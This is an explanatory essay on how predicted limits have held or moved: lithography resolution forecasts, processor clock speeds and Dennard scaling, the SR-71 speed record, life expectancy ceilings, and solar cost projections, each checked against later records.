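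## Chip-making: a predicted limit that moved and one that held

A theorem's conditions are explicit, so anyone can check which of them a new design changes. Engineers usually predict the limit of an industrial technology less formally, by putting numbers from current practice into a sound physical formula, and some of those numbers may change. Chip-makers have made two such predictions that can be checked against later records. In the late 1970s, they expected optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light, to reach its limit within a few years, but it kept improving for four decades. In 2001, Intel expected processors to run at nearly 20 billion cycles a second by about 2007, but the fastest today run at about 6 billion.

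### Optical lithography

To print a circuit, a chip-maker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. A machine called an aligner then projects the image of a template, or mask, onto the resist. Chemicals strip away the exposed areas, and the remaining pattern guides the next manufacturing step. In the early 1990s a chip could need up to twenty such patterns, each lined up precisely with the one below. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so manufacturers judged aligners mainly by the smallest feature they could print. Aligners of the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed features of 10 to 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). By the early 1990s they cost two or three million dollars and printed features well under one micron.

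In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), Rebecca Henderson studied how the expected limit of these machines moved. She collected the development costs and sales revenue of every aligner project from 1962, when work on the first commercial product began, to 1986. In 1987 and 1988 she interviewed more than a hundred designers, executives and other observers, then sent them her histories of the firms they knew for correction. The journal *Research Policy* published the study in 1995.

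People in the industry had been predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths than light, so they should print finer lines. In 1977, one trade journal called the electron beam a practical production tool, and in 1982 another called X-ray lithography "Optical's Heir". IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Optical machines still dominated production when Henderson wrote.

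The predictions started from the Rayleigh criterion, which gives the finest detail that an aligner can focus:

resolution = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

A smaller figure is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and *k*₁ is a constant that sums up the quality of the lens, the resist and the manufacturing process. In the late 1970s experts put *k*₁ at about 1 and believed the aperture could not go much above 0.167. The aligners of the time used light of 0.436 microns, which gives a limit of 0.436/0.167, or 2.6 microns. The shortest wavelength that seemed practical was about 0.240 microns, which lowers the limit to 1.44 microns. On these assumptions, anything finer would need X-rays or electrons.

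Henderson mistakenly calls light of 0.240 microns the "i-line". The i-line of a mercury lamp is at 0.365 microns, the figure Adner and Kapoor (2016) use in their later history of the industry, *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*. A wavelength of 0.365 microns would have put the predicted limit at 2.2 microns, even further from what happened.

The aperture limit of 0.167 came partly from what chip-makers demanded. An image is sharp only within a certain distance above and below the plane of focus, and a wafer is never perfectly flat or perfectly placed. This distance is the depth of focus:

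depth of focus = *k*₂ × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Here *k*₂ is 0.5. In the early 1980s chip-makers wanted a depth of focus about three times the resolution. With *k*₁ at 1, dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of 0.5 divided by the aperture. The ratio is 3 at an aperture of about 0.167, and a larger aperture leaves too little margin for error. The wavelength cancels out, so shortening it improves the resolution without changing the ratio. Shorter wavelengths therefore looked like the only practical way forward.

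During the 1980s all the other numbers changed. The scanning aligners that dominated the market until about 1980 focused light with mirrors, which were very difficult to build with an aperture above 0.167. Aligners with glass lenses, introduced in 1978, avoided this problem. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of advances in lens design, although experts had considered glass optics a mature science with little left to gain. The advances took some years to reach their Western rivals.

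A bigger lens would still have been useless to a chip-maker who insisted on a ratio of 3 to 1. But chip-makers spent more and more time managing focus, and by the early 1990s the leading ones could work with a ratio of about 1 to 1, which allows an aperture of 0.5 by the same division as before. Better resists and tighter process control also reduced *k*₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 or less in research settings. The table shows the limit recalculated after each change.

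| Assumptions | Aperture | *k*₁ | Limit at 0.436 microns | Limit at 0.240 microns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.61 | 1.44 |
| Better lenses, and users who accept 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| The same, with factory *k*₁ of the early 1990s | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| The same, with research *k*₁ | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The limit fell to a sixth of its original value with no change in wavelength. A larger aperture contributed a factor of three and a lower *k*₁ a factor of two. This was a bypass, as the first section uses the term, because the Rayleigh criterion still held for all these machines.

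Henderson attributes the mistake to years of refining one design, which had made some facts so familiar that nobody examined them. Engineers knew what lenses could do and how much error their customers would tolerate, and they put these figures into the formula as if they were physical constants. The worst case was *k*₁, which condensed a great deal of poorly understood knowledge about a manufacturing process into one number. Henderson also points out that the error would have stayed hidden if X-ray or electron-beam machines had taken over on schedule, because historians could have written that wavelengths shrank until the Rayleigh criterion ended the technology.

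A belief that a technology has reached its limit can also be self-fulfilling. Firms that think a technology is near its limit move their money and engineers to its successor. The old technology then stops improving, which seems to confirm the belief. Henderson cites work by Clayton Christensen on disk drives, in which predictions of limits inside particular firms became self-fulfilling. She thought such beliefs had influenced investment and users' behaviour in lithography too, though she based this on preliminary work. IBM's billion-dollar spending on X-rays fits her account, but the belief did not prove self-fulfilling because other firms kept developing lenses and chip-makers kept buying them. Competition from a successor can even speed up improvement in the older technology. Henderson mentions earlier research on gas lighting, which improved so much when electric light arrived that it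 nearly bankrupted Edison's company.

### Lithography after 1994

Henderson reported that experts now put the limit at about 0.2 microns, and that at the current pace another technology would have to take over the most advanced work within three or four years. This limit also moved. Chip-makers measure progress by the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) is part of the industry's joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). It dates the start of volume production of memory chips to 2000 for a half-pitch of 0.18 microns and 2002 for 0.13 microns. Manufacturers printed both with ultraviolet light.

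Adner and Kapoor examined all ten new generations of lithography equipment that came to market between 1972 and 2009, using sales data and interviews with 32 industry experts. Seven became market leaders, all of which used light. The three that failed were electron-beam, X-ray and short-wavelength ultraviolet (157-nanometre) systems.

Even among the successful generations, progress could be slow: machines using 248-nanometre light took eleven years to overtake the i-line machines. The shorter wavelength required a new resist chemistry, which took several years to develop. Meanwhile, a mask technique called phase shifting improved the resolution of the i-line machines from 500 to 350 nanometres, so the new machines had to outperform better machines than those they were designed to replace.

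In explaining why X-ray lithography failed, Henderson emphasised how far optical machines had improved, whereas Adner and Kapoor attribute the failure largely to the difficulties of the X-ray technology itself, especially its masks and resists. Henderson's account contains evidence for both views. The first X-ray aligners had a target of 1 to 1.5 microns, and by 1994 they had to reach about 0.1 to be worth buying. But X-ray masks had to be the same size as the finished pattern, while optical masks could be five times larger, and powerful X-ray sources were extremely expensive. This matters for judging the old forecasts, because a successor can fail because it is hard to build, and its failure is then weak evidence of how much the older technology can still improve.

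The 2001 edition of the roadmap predicted another limit. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the roadmap's design group, shows optical lithography lasting until the 65-nanometre generation of 2007. For the 45-nanometre generation of 2010, the roadmap listed only alternatives such as extreme ultraviolet and electron beams. It listed 157-nanometre light as one of the options on the way there. Chip-makers instead kept 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion that was not among the roadmap's options. The numerical aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. Water bends light more than air does and raises this maximum to 1.44 at 193 nanometres. Immersion machines went on sale in 2005, and later versions reached an aperture of 1.35.

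Immersion lithography brought the industry close to a limit set by diffraction. However good the resist, a single exposure cannot print evenly spaced lines at a half-pitch with *k*₁ below 0.25. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35, the smallest possible half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193/1.35, or about 36 nanometres.

Chip-makers got past this limit with multiple patterning, in which a single exposure no longer has to print the whole pattern. In the simplest form, one exposure prints every second line and another prints the lines in between. In another form, the manufacturer prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and dissolves the lines, which leaves two strips of film in place of each line. The Rayleigh criterion still applies to every exposure, but the finished pattern is finer than any one exposure could produce. In *Forecasting Optical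 Lithography*, a 2016 conference abstract, Donis Flagello reported that factories were printing features at one-twentieth of the wavelength, or about 10 nanometres, and wrote that "nobody predicted this."

Immersion and multiple patterning extended the existing technology, but extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography replaced it for the finest layers of the most advanced chips. EUV uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which glass and even air absorb, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They also need reflective masks and a different kind of light source. Flagello noted that forecasters had expected EUV in factories for the 45-nanometre generation, and he still considered its value questionable. He worked for Nikon, which made the optical machines that EUV would displace. Samsung began volume production with EUV in 2018, and the Taiwanese manufacturer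 TSMC did so in 2019.

EUV grew out of research on soft X-rays, so the forecasters of the late 1970s were roughly right about what would replace ordinary light. But they were off by about four decades on the date of the switch, and by a factor of about a hundred on the feature size at which it would happen. Cost caused much of the delay. *Limits of Lithography* (2001), a paper from Bell Labs, observed that it had always been cheaper to improve optical machines a little than to replace them. Older ultraviolet machines still print most of the layers in chips that use EUV.

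### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. For about thirty years, the smaller transistors that lithography made possible also allowed faster clocks without extra heat, for reasons that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974.

The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores for each volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. In Dennard scaling, engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage to the same fraction of their former values. If that fraction is 0.7, capacitance also falls to 0.7, *V*² falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as fast. The product is 0.49, so each transistor uses about half as much power. It also takes up about half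 the area, so the chip can hold twice as many transistors, running 43 per cent faster, and produce the same heat per square millimetre as before. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues note in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that manufacturers never followed the rules exactly but could rely on the benefits for thirty years.

The voltage has to fall with each generation of chips. Otherwise, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the space, and heat per square millimetre doubles.

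Lower voltages became impractical because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage, and engineers have to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. However, some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through a transistor that is off. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase this leakage up to tenfold. In the 2001 roadmap, as Kahng presents it, the threshold was to fall from 0.19 volts to 0.003 volts by 2016. That is about three steps of 60 millivolts, which is consistent with the thousandfold rise in leakage that the roadmap showed. For transistors that work this way, the 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, and better manufacturing cannot reduce it.

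By the mid-2000s, leakage made up a large part of a processor's power use, and designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Rambus, a chip technology company, describes a general consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007.

The industry had forecast much higher speeds. In June 2001 Intel (2001) announced experimental transistors that would allow processors with a billion transistors to run at close to 20 GHz in about 2007, and one of its researchers said that the company had still not found a fundamental limit to making silicon transistors smaller. That December, Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001) reported a goal of ten times the speed of existing processors with no increase in power. Intel was right about transistor numbers and passed a billion in 2006. The industry roadmaps forecast lower speeds than Intel did, but these were also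 far too high. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) gives a figure from the 1999 edition, which appears in the table with figures from the next two full editions, all in GHz.

| | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 roadmap | 4.15 | | | |
| 2001 roadmap | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 28.8 |
| 2003 roadmap | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 39.7 |
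| Fastest processor released by then | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

The first speed in the last row is for an Intel Pentium 4, and the others are for IBM server and mainframe processors.

The 2003 roadmap contained evidence against its own forecast. It postponed half-volt high-performance processors from 2013 until after 2018, yet raised the clock speed expected in 2016 by more than a third. Its figures for 2003 to 2018 imply about 31 times as many transistors in the same area, each with less than a fifth of the capacitance, running at 58% of the voltage and 18 times the clock speed. If the same share of transistors switched in each clock cycle, the chip would need about 34 times as much power, but the roadmap only allowed power to double, from 149 to 300 watts. The calculation is rough, because designers can turn off parts of a chip and run others slowly. But Kahng had already written in his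 slides on the previous edition that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016.

Kahng also gave a reason for doubt unrelated to heat. Clock speeds had been doubling with each generation, but only half of this improvement came from faster transistors. The other half came from dividing the work into shorter steps, each with fewer transistors switching one after another. Designers were close to the shortest practical step, and Kahng wrote in his slides that the doubling could not continue. One slide showed an older scenario in which speeds improved only through smaller transistors, doubling every six years after 2005 and reaching 4.8 GHz in 2014. That was close to the actual result, as the fastest desktop processors that year ran at between 4 and 5 GHz.

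The figures were high partly because they were not purely forecasts. According to the 2003 roadmap, semiconductor companies often treated its figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, notes that scholars have similarly described Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms and their suppliers planned around it and worked to make it true. The same firms had similar targets for clock speed, but it did not keep rising. Readers could also mistake the targets for data. In *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart for Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the points up to 1999 come from historical data and the points for 2001 to 2016 come from the roadmap.

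Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and turned to putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. By 2007 it was planning chips with up to eight cores, according to *Intel Outlines Processor Roadmap* (2007). Desktop clock speeds, which had previously doubled about every two years, have since risen slowly. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, released in 2024, can briefly reach 6.2 GHz. That is 63 per cent faster than the Pentium 4 of twenty years earlier, or about 2.5 per cent a year. Enthusiasts have run processors at more than 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium, so the limit applies to silicon chips with affordable cooling.

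Additional cores helped because slower processors use power more efficiently. If a designer reduces both the clock speed and the voltage of a core by 20 per cent, its power use falls to 0.8³, or about half, of what it was. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do up to 1.6 times as much work. The second core only helps if the work can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

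Total performance rose greatly for work that can be split into parts and done simultaneously. A 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 could do at most about 15 billion arithmetic operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip used mainly for AI, can do about 67 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many, at a clock speed of about 2 GHz. It has 640 times as many transistors and uses six times as much power. Because the chip is much larger, it produces slightly less heat per square centimetre than the Pentium 4 did.

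The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually melt a chip. This holds only if all the transistors are busy and their clock speed keeps rising. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years after 2005 because designers held clock speeds nearly steady and left parts of the chip idle. The end of Dennard scaling slowed improvements in efficiency. When voltage stays constant, the energy needed for each switch falls only as fast as the capacitance, so each generation can do about 40 per cent more work than the last for the same energy. Under Dennard scaling, each generation could do nearly three times as much work as the last.

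A forecaster in 2004 could therefore have correctly predicted that clock speeds would nearly stop rising, but mistakenly concluded that computers would nearly stop improving. Clock speed was only one measure of performance, and buyers cared about others.

### The airspeed record

A record can also stand because nobody pays to break it. On 28 July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, flew at 2,193 miles an hour. This is still the official speed record for a jet aircraft that takes off under its own power. The record had roughly doubled since 1956, when it was 1,132 miles an hour.

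Higher speeds are difficult because air that comes to rest against the front of an aircraft heats up in proportion to the square of the speed. At the SR-71's record speed, the increase is about 480 degrees Celsius. At twice that speed it would be about 1,900 degrees, more than enough to melt the titanium Lockheed used for most of the aircraft. But higher speeds are possible. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane launched from a bomber, had already reached 4,520 miles an hour in 1967.

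Demand also fell. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's work, and the US Air Force first retired the aircraft in 1990, largely because of its cost. Airlines had little use for such speeds. Even Concorde, at about 1,350 miles an hour, burned too much fuel to attract more than two airlines. The record has therefore stood for fifty years because of both physics and a lack of motive, and its age doesn't show how much each contributed.

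Clock speed is better evidence of a limit because manufacturers had strong reasons to go faster. Intel had announced a date, had competitors and could charge more for faster processors, yet it gave up. The best evidence is the explanation of why voltage could not keep falling. Anyone can check that explanation separately from the record, and it depends on a constant that engineers cannot change. The limit predicted for lithography in the 1970s depended on an aperture, a tolerance and a value of *k*₁, all of which engineers later improved.

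Case histories can reveal such mechanisms but, like lists of bad predictions, cannot show how often predicted limits turn out to be wrong. People remember the lithography forecasts because they were wrong so many times, and writers choose clock speed as an example because its trend changed so abruptly. The chip industry's record could have misled a forecaster in either direction. Khan describes failed predictions of limits to semiconductor progress from the 1960s to the 1980s, followed by new warnings in the early 2000s about limits in the materials. In 2001 the earlier false alarms were a fair reason to distrust new warnings, but they gave no information about leakage. When Khan finished in 2017, an industry research programme to find a successor to the silicon transistor had run for more than a decade without finding one.

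## Lists of predicted ceilings checked against later records

Experts' published ceilings in a field can be listed with their values and dates, then compared with what happened later. This is a broader test than a case history. The best-documented list is for human life expectancy, which is an outcome of medicine and living conditions rather than a technology. It is included only because researchers have published so many ceilings for it and the records go back so far. There is a shorter record of the same kind for solar power.

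### The record and the ceilings

Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if death rates at every age stayed as they were in the year of their birth. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) took the highest national figure for women in each year from 1840 to 2000. This record, which they called best-practice life expectancy, rose almost linearly, by about three months per year. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher later extended the series in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*. It runs from 46 years in Sweden in 1840 to just over 87 in Japan in 2017.

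Oeppen and Vaupel compared this line with limits others had put on life expectancy. A longer version of their article, in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006), cites seventeen publications as examples of the opposing view. Some are by individual researchers, and others are official projections from the United Nations and Japan's population institute. The article does not explain how they searched for these publications. Roser (2020), in *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, redrew their chart with later data and reported that, on average, the record passed the ceilings within five years of their publication.

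One of the earliest predicted ceilings had already been exceeded when it was published. In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at an American life insurance company, estimated the lowest achievable death rate at each age and arrived at a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. He used American figures and assumed no radical innovations. Life expectancy in the United States was then about 57, but for women in New Zealand it was already over 65.

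The New Zealand figures are doubtful evidence, however. They left out the Maori population and covered a small number of women, most of them immigrants from Europe and unusually healthy. Vallin and Meslé, in *Highest Life Expectancies*, excluded New Zealand for this reason and fitted a line to the remaining record from 1886 to 1960. Their line passes Dublin's ceiling of 64.75 years in 1924 and reaches about 66 in 1928, so the ceiling fails on the stricter data too. It lasted longer in the American population Dublin had studied, where women passed it in the late 1930s and men about ten years later. How long a ceiling lasts therefore depends on the population measured, and the time is shortest for the world's longest-lived women.

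The people Oeppen and Vaupel cite made different kinds of claims. In 1947 a report for the US Census Bureau gave 72.1 years as the upper limit of life expectancy for native white American men in 2000, and described this as close to what they could attain at the "biological minimum of mortality". Life expectancy for white American men in 2000 was more than two years higher. In 1973 the demographer Tomas Frejka considered 77.5 years the most likely limit, but he added that mortality might take a completely different course. Other entries are ordinary forecasts for a particular year, so life expectancy passing one of them early shows that the forecast was too low but does not refute a ceiling.

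### How straight the line is

Oeppen and Vaupel's main argument was independent of the list. They reasoned that if life expectancy were close to a maximum, growth in the record should be slowing, and it was not. Critics replied that the trend is less linear than it looks.

Ronald Lee, a demographer at Berkeley, calculated the average gains in Oeppen and Vaupel's data for a chapter in the Swedish volume. Vallin and Meslé (2009) went back to 1750 in *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*. They dropped New Zealand and early figures from Norway, where death registration was incomplete, and found that the line breaks into segments. Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues (2021) added a decade in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, a conference paper whose results they called tentative. The table gives the gains in years of life per calendar year.

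| Record series | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, women | 0.24 (1840–1900) | 0.27 (1900–1950) | 0.23 (1950–2000) |
| Lee, men | 0.24 (1840–1900) | 0.26 (1900–1950) | 0.15 (1950–2000) |
| Vallin and Meslé, women | 0.12 (1790–1885) | 0.32 (1886–1960) | 0.23 (from 1960) |
| Spijker and colleagues, women | 0.31 (1870–1960) | 0.23 (1960–2009) | 0.15 (2009–2019) |

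Vallin and Meslé connected each segment with a type of medical progress. Gains were slow while societies were first beginning to control famine and infection. They became much faster when vaccines and later antibiotics arrived, then slowed again in the 1960s, when further progress depended on reducing heart disease and strokes.

Vaupel and colleagues replied that the slope since 1960 is about the same as the slope of the original line, which starts in 1840. This is a fair reply to Vallin and Meslé, whose middle segment was unusually steep, but it does not cover the slower decade after 2009. Using women's records also made the line look straighter, since the rise in the men's record had slowed markedly by 2000.

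Nobody has a good explanation for why the record should follow a straight line at all. Among adults, the risk of death rises roughly exponentially with age, by about 10 per cent for each extra year. Call this rate *θ*, and suppose that progress lowers the risk at every age by a proportion *ρ* each year. The risk at age *x* in year *t* is then

*m*(*x*, *t*) = *A* e^(*θx* − *ρt*) = *A* e^(*θ*(*x* − *ρt*/*θ*))

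where *A* is a constant. Each calendar year moves the whole curve *ρ*/*θ* years up the age scale. If death rates fall by 1 per cent a year, that is a tenth of a year, or one extra year of life per decade. Gaining a quarter of a year per year requires death rates to fall by 2.5 per cent every year. Oeppen and Vaupel used this relationship against the objection that each additional year of life must be harder to win than the last. Equal gains do require ever larger cuts in mortality, as the objection holds, but steady proportional progress supplies them.

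Lee pointed out that the relationship holds only when few people die young. He took the average rate at which Swedish death rates fell at each age between 1861 and 1961 and applied it for 200 years. Life expectancy in this simulation rose quickly at first and then slowed. The actual record stayed nearly straight because death rates at older ages began to fall faster just as deaths among the young became too rare to make much difference. Lee could not explain this and said he had no reason to think the line would or would not continue.

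### Olshansky's ceiling of 85 years

S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, has defended a limit on life expectancy since 1990. He recalls in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* how he and his colleagues calculated what medicine could still add. They estimated that curing cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years, and curing heart disease by about four and a half. Curing all fatal diseases would bring it to about 90. The gains are small because a person saved from one disease is still ageing and will soon be vulnerable to another. They predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85 years, or 88 for women and 82 for men, as long as ageing itself stayed the same. This is a design limit with a stated condition, and a treatment that slowed ageing would bypass it.

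Japan has now reached these numbers almost exactly. *Three decades of population health changes in Japan, 1990–2021* estimates life expectancy in 2021 at 85.2 years for both sexes, 88.1 for women and 82.2 for men, all just above Olshansky's figures. Japan's official life tables for the same year are at least half a year lower, which puts all three just below. Life expectancy for both sexes was 79.4 years in 1990, 5.6 years below the ceiling, and on the higher estimate it rose by 5.8 years. A few more decades near 85 would support Olshansky, while a rise to 88 for both sexes would refute him unless people had found a way to slow ageing by then.

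Olshansky goes further in a 2024 follow-up in *Nature Aging*, which he says demonstrated "definitively" that the period of rapid increases is over. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations has risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990. That is roughly 0.22 years per year over about three decades, nearly the same rate at which the record has risen since 1960. The total is therefore evidence against forecasts of acceleration, but evidence for a slowdown has to come from how gains changed within the period. The follow-up did find that they had slowed.

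The two sides differ most about how many people will live to 100. In the 2024 paper, the likely maximum is 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men unless ageing can be slowed considerably, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a German summary. Vaupel and others wrote in 2009 that most children born since 2000 in long-lived countries would reach 100 if progress continued at its past pace. In *Research versus Rhetoric*, Vaupel and Rau (2013) complained that Olshansky and a co-author had quoted a version of this forecast without the "if". Critics of optimistic forecasts can evidently omit conditions too, as compilers of failed predictions omitted Newcomb's.

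### Forecasts for people already born

Ordinary life expectancy is the average lifespan of an imaginary group who live their whole lives under the death rates of a single year. Real people benefit from progress made after their birth. Cohort life expectancy is the average for everyone born in a given year, and nobody can calculate it in full until almost all of them have died.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) estimates life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. It uses six methods to forecast the death rates these people have yet to face. For women born between 1900 and 1938, record life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth. If this had continued, women born in 1980 would have had a life expectancy of 100. All six methods instead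 gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a reduction of 37 to 52 per cent, and no group in the study had a forecast life expectancy of 100.

Some of these methods have been too pessimistic in the past. Andrade and colleagues therefore applied five of them to people born between 1919 and 1938, for whom the outcome is known. The forecasts missed the actual record by an average of 0.4 to 2.4 years, depending on the method. These errors were 13 to 79 per cent as large as the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, so past bias could explain most of the predicted slowdown under the worst method, but not all of it under any method.

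Much of the slowdown has already happened, because it comes from ages that everyone in the study has already passed. In Switzerland, which often held the record, ages under five account for 54 per cent of the drop in gains, and ages under 20 for 70 per cent. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the future rate of improvement at all ages, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per year of birth, still below the 0.52 for those born between 1900 and 1938. Child mortality in rich countries is so close to zero that reducing it further can add little. This removes one source of longer lives but does not set a maximum, and Andrade and colleagues wrote that their results were not evidence for or against a biological limit.

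A slowdown would refute the forecast that the record will keep rising in a straight line, but ceilings the record has already passed, such as Dublin's, would still be wrong. A slower rise would not establish a new ceiling either. Spijker and colleagues found no evidence that the record had reached a limit, and extending even their slowest slope, 0.15 years per year, gives a life expectancy of 99.4 for women in the leading country in 2100. Of the ceilings described here, only Olshansky's is still close enough to the record for a slowdown to support it, and the gains would have to stop or nearly stop.

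### Maximum lifespan

Life expectancy is different from the maximum human lifespan. Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122, had the longest life on record. Life expectancy could rise to 100 without anyone breaking her record if almost everyone died between 90 and 110.

An analysis by Jan Vijg and colleagues, announced by the Albert Einstein College of Medicine (2016), put the maximum human lifespan at about 115 years, with occasional exceptions such as Calment. They found that the highest reported age at death had stopped rising in about 1995, and calculated that the chance of anyone in the world living to 125 in a given year is less than 1 in 10,000. Vijg accepted that average life expectancy might keep rising. Other researchers repeated the analysis on the same data and concluded that the upper limit was rising rapidly.

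Vaupel and colleagues objected that a long gap between records is weak evidence of a limit. Between 1899 and 2014, records for the longest life lasted about 12 years on average, but one lasted 52. They also cited studies in which the risk of dying levels off at about 50 per cent a year from age 105 or 110. At that rate, one in 4,096 (2^12) people who reach 110 will live to 122, and one in 32,768 (2^15) will live to 125. The longest life would then depend mainly on how many people reach 110 and would tend to rise slowly as that number grew.

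### Solar power: floor costs and yearly installations

Economists who model the energy system need to estimate what solar power will cost decades from now. Many use a learning curve, in which the cost falls by a fixed proportion every time the total amount ever built doubles. For solar modules this proportion has been about 20 per cent. The curve eventually approaches zero, but glass, metal and labour always cost something, so modellers often add a floor cost, which is the lowest cost the model allows. If a solar installation costs $4 per watt, each doubling cuts this by 20 per cent, and the floor is $1, the cost reaches the floor after slightly more than six doublings and then stops falling.

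A floor cost, the lowest cost a model allows a technology to reach, is a ceiling on progress. Estimates of it based on current practice can be far too pessimistic, as the early limits for lithography were. In a 2022 paper in *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford found that solar power had become cheaper than floor costs used in models. They also collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year, and all were below 6 per cent. The actual figure was about 15 per cent. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23 per cent, the highest to less than 46 per cent, and the actual rate to about 80 per cent.

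A floor that is too high also reduces the amount of solar power that most of these models install, because they calculate the cheapest mix of energy sources. Installing fewer panels means fewer doublings, so the learning curve produces a smaller fall in cost.

Many readers thought the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made a similar mistake about quantities. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* contains scenarios for every major energy source. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual yearly solar installations. (The essay wrongly credits the projections to a "World Energy Organization".) In edition after edition, projected yearly installations stay roughly level after publication, while actual installations keep growing. In a 2015 study, Matthieu Metayer, Christian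 Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell noted that the 2010 edition showed world solar capacity reaching 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that total in early 2015 and had about ten times as much by 2024.

The IEA says that these scenarios are not forecasts but calculations of what would follow from stated assumptions. The central scenario in those years assumed only policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so if installations exceeded it because of later subsidies, the agency had not made an error. This defence works well for any single edition but less well for the whole series. When actual installations exceed the scenario year after year, readers have reason to expect the next scenario to be too low as well, whatever its purpose. The agency also publishes five-year projections of renewable power that it does call forecasts, and it has repeatedly had to revise those upwards.

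### How the lists were made

Neither Oeppen and Vaupel nor Astral Codex Ten tried to draw a fair sample. Oeppen and Vaupel wanted to discredit the belief in an approaching limit and called its record "ludicrous". Astral Codex Ten includes the solar projections in a "hall of fame" of wrongly predicted plateaus, alongside United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would level off. These collections are better evidence than lists of famous bad predictions, because most entries have a number that readers can check against later measurements. But their compilers had more reason to look for ceilings that failed than for ceilings that held. The average delay of five years has a related weakness, because it can include only ceilings that the record has passed.

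The failures are also not fully independent. The seventeen publications in the 2006 article come from only nine authors, teams or institutions. Five are successive United Nations projections, and Dublin and Olshansky each appear twice. The IEA revised much the same model every year to produce its outlooks. If each edition repeats the same wrong assumption, ten failed projections are closer to one mistake than to ten.

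Using a record series makes the test stricter. This is fair when the ceiling is meant to apply to every population, because one population that exceeds it refutes it. But a record series can hide slowdowns, since another country may take the lead when the leader's progress slows. According to Vallin and Meslé, the lead passed from Norway to Australia and Canada, then to Norway and Iceland, and in 1984 to Japan. Women in Hong Kong have outlived women in Japan since 2013, but the series excludes them because Hong Kong is not a country.

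Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015), in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy and in Child, Adult*, estimated that average gains in life expectancy across 166 countries slowed from 5.9 to 4.0 months per year between 1950 and 2010, while the women's record stayed close to its linear trend of three months per year. Even the slower average gain exceeded the record's because poorer countries were catching up.

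Researchers compiled these lists because experts in the two fields had been wrong so often, so the high failure rate is not a base rate for technology in general. Life expectancy and the cost of solar power, unlike many measures, can also improve through very different kinds of progress. After vaccines had produced most of their gains in life expectancy, drugs for heart disease could add more. Processor clock speed depended much more heavily on a single factor, voltage. Ceilings on measures like clock speed may hold more often, but finding out would require a separate collection of predictions.

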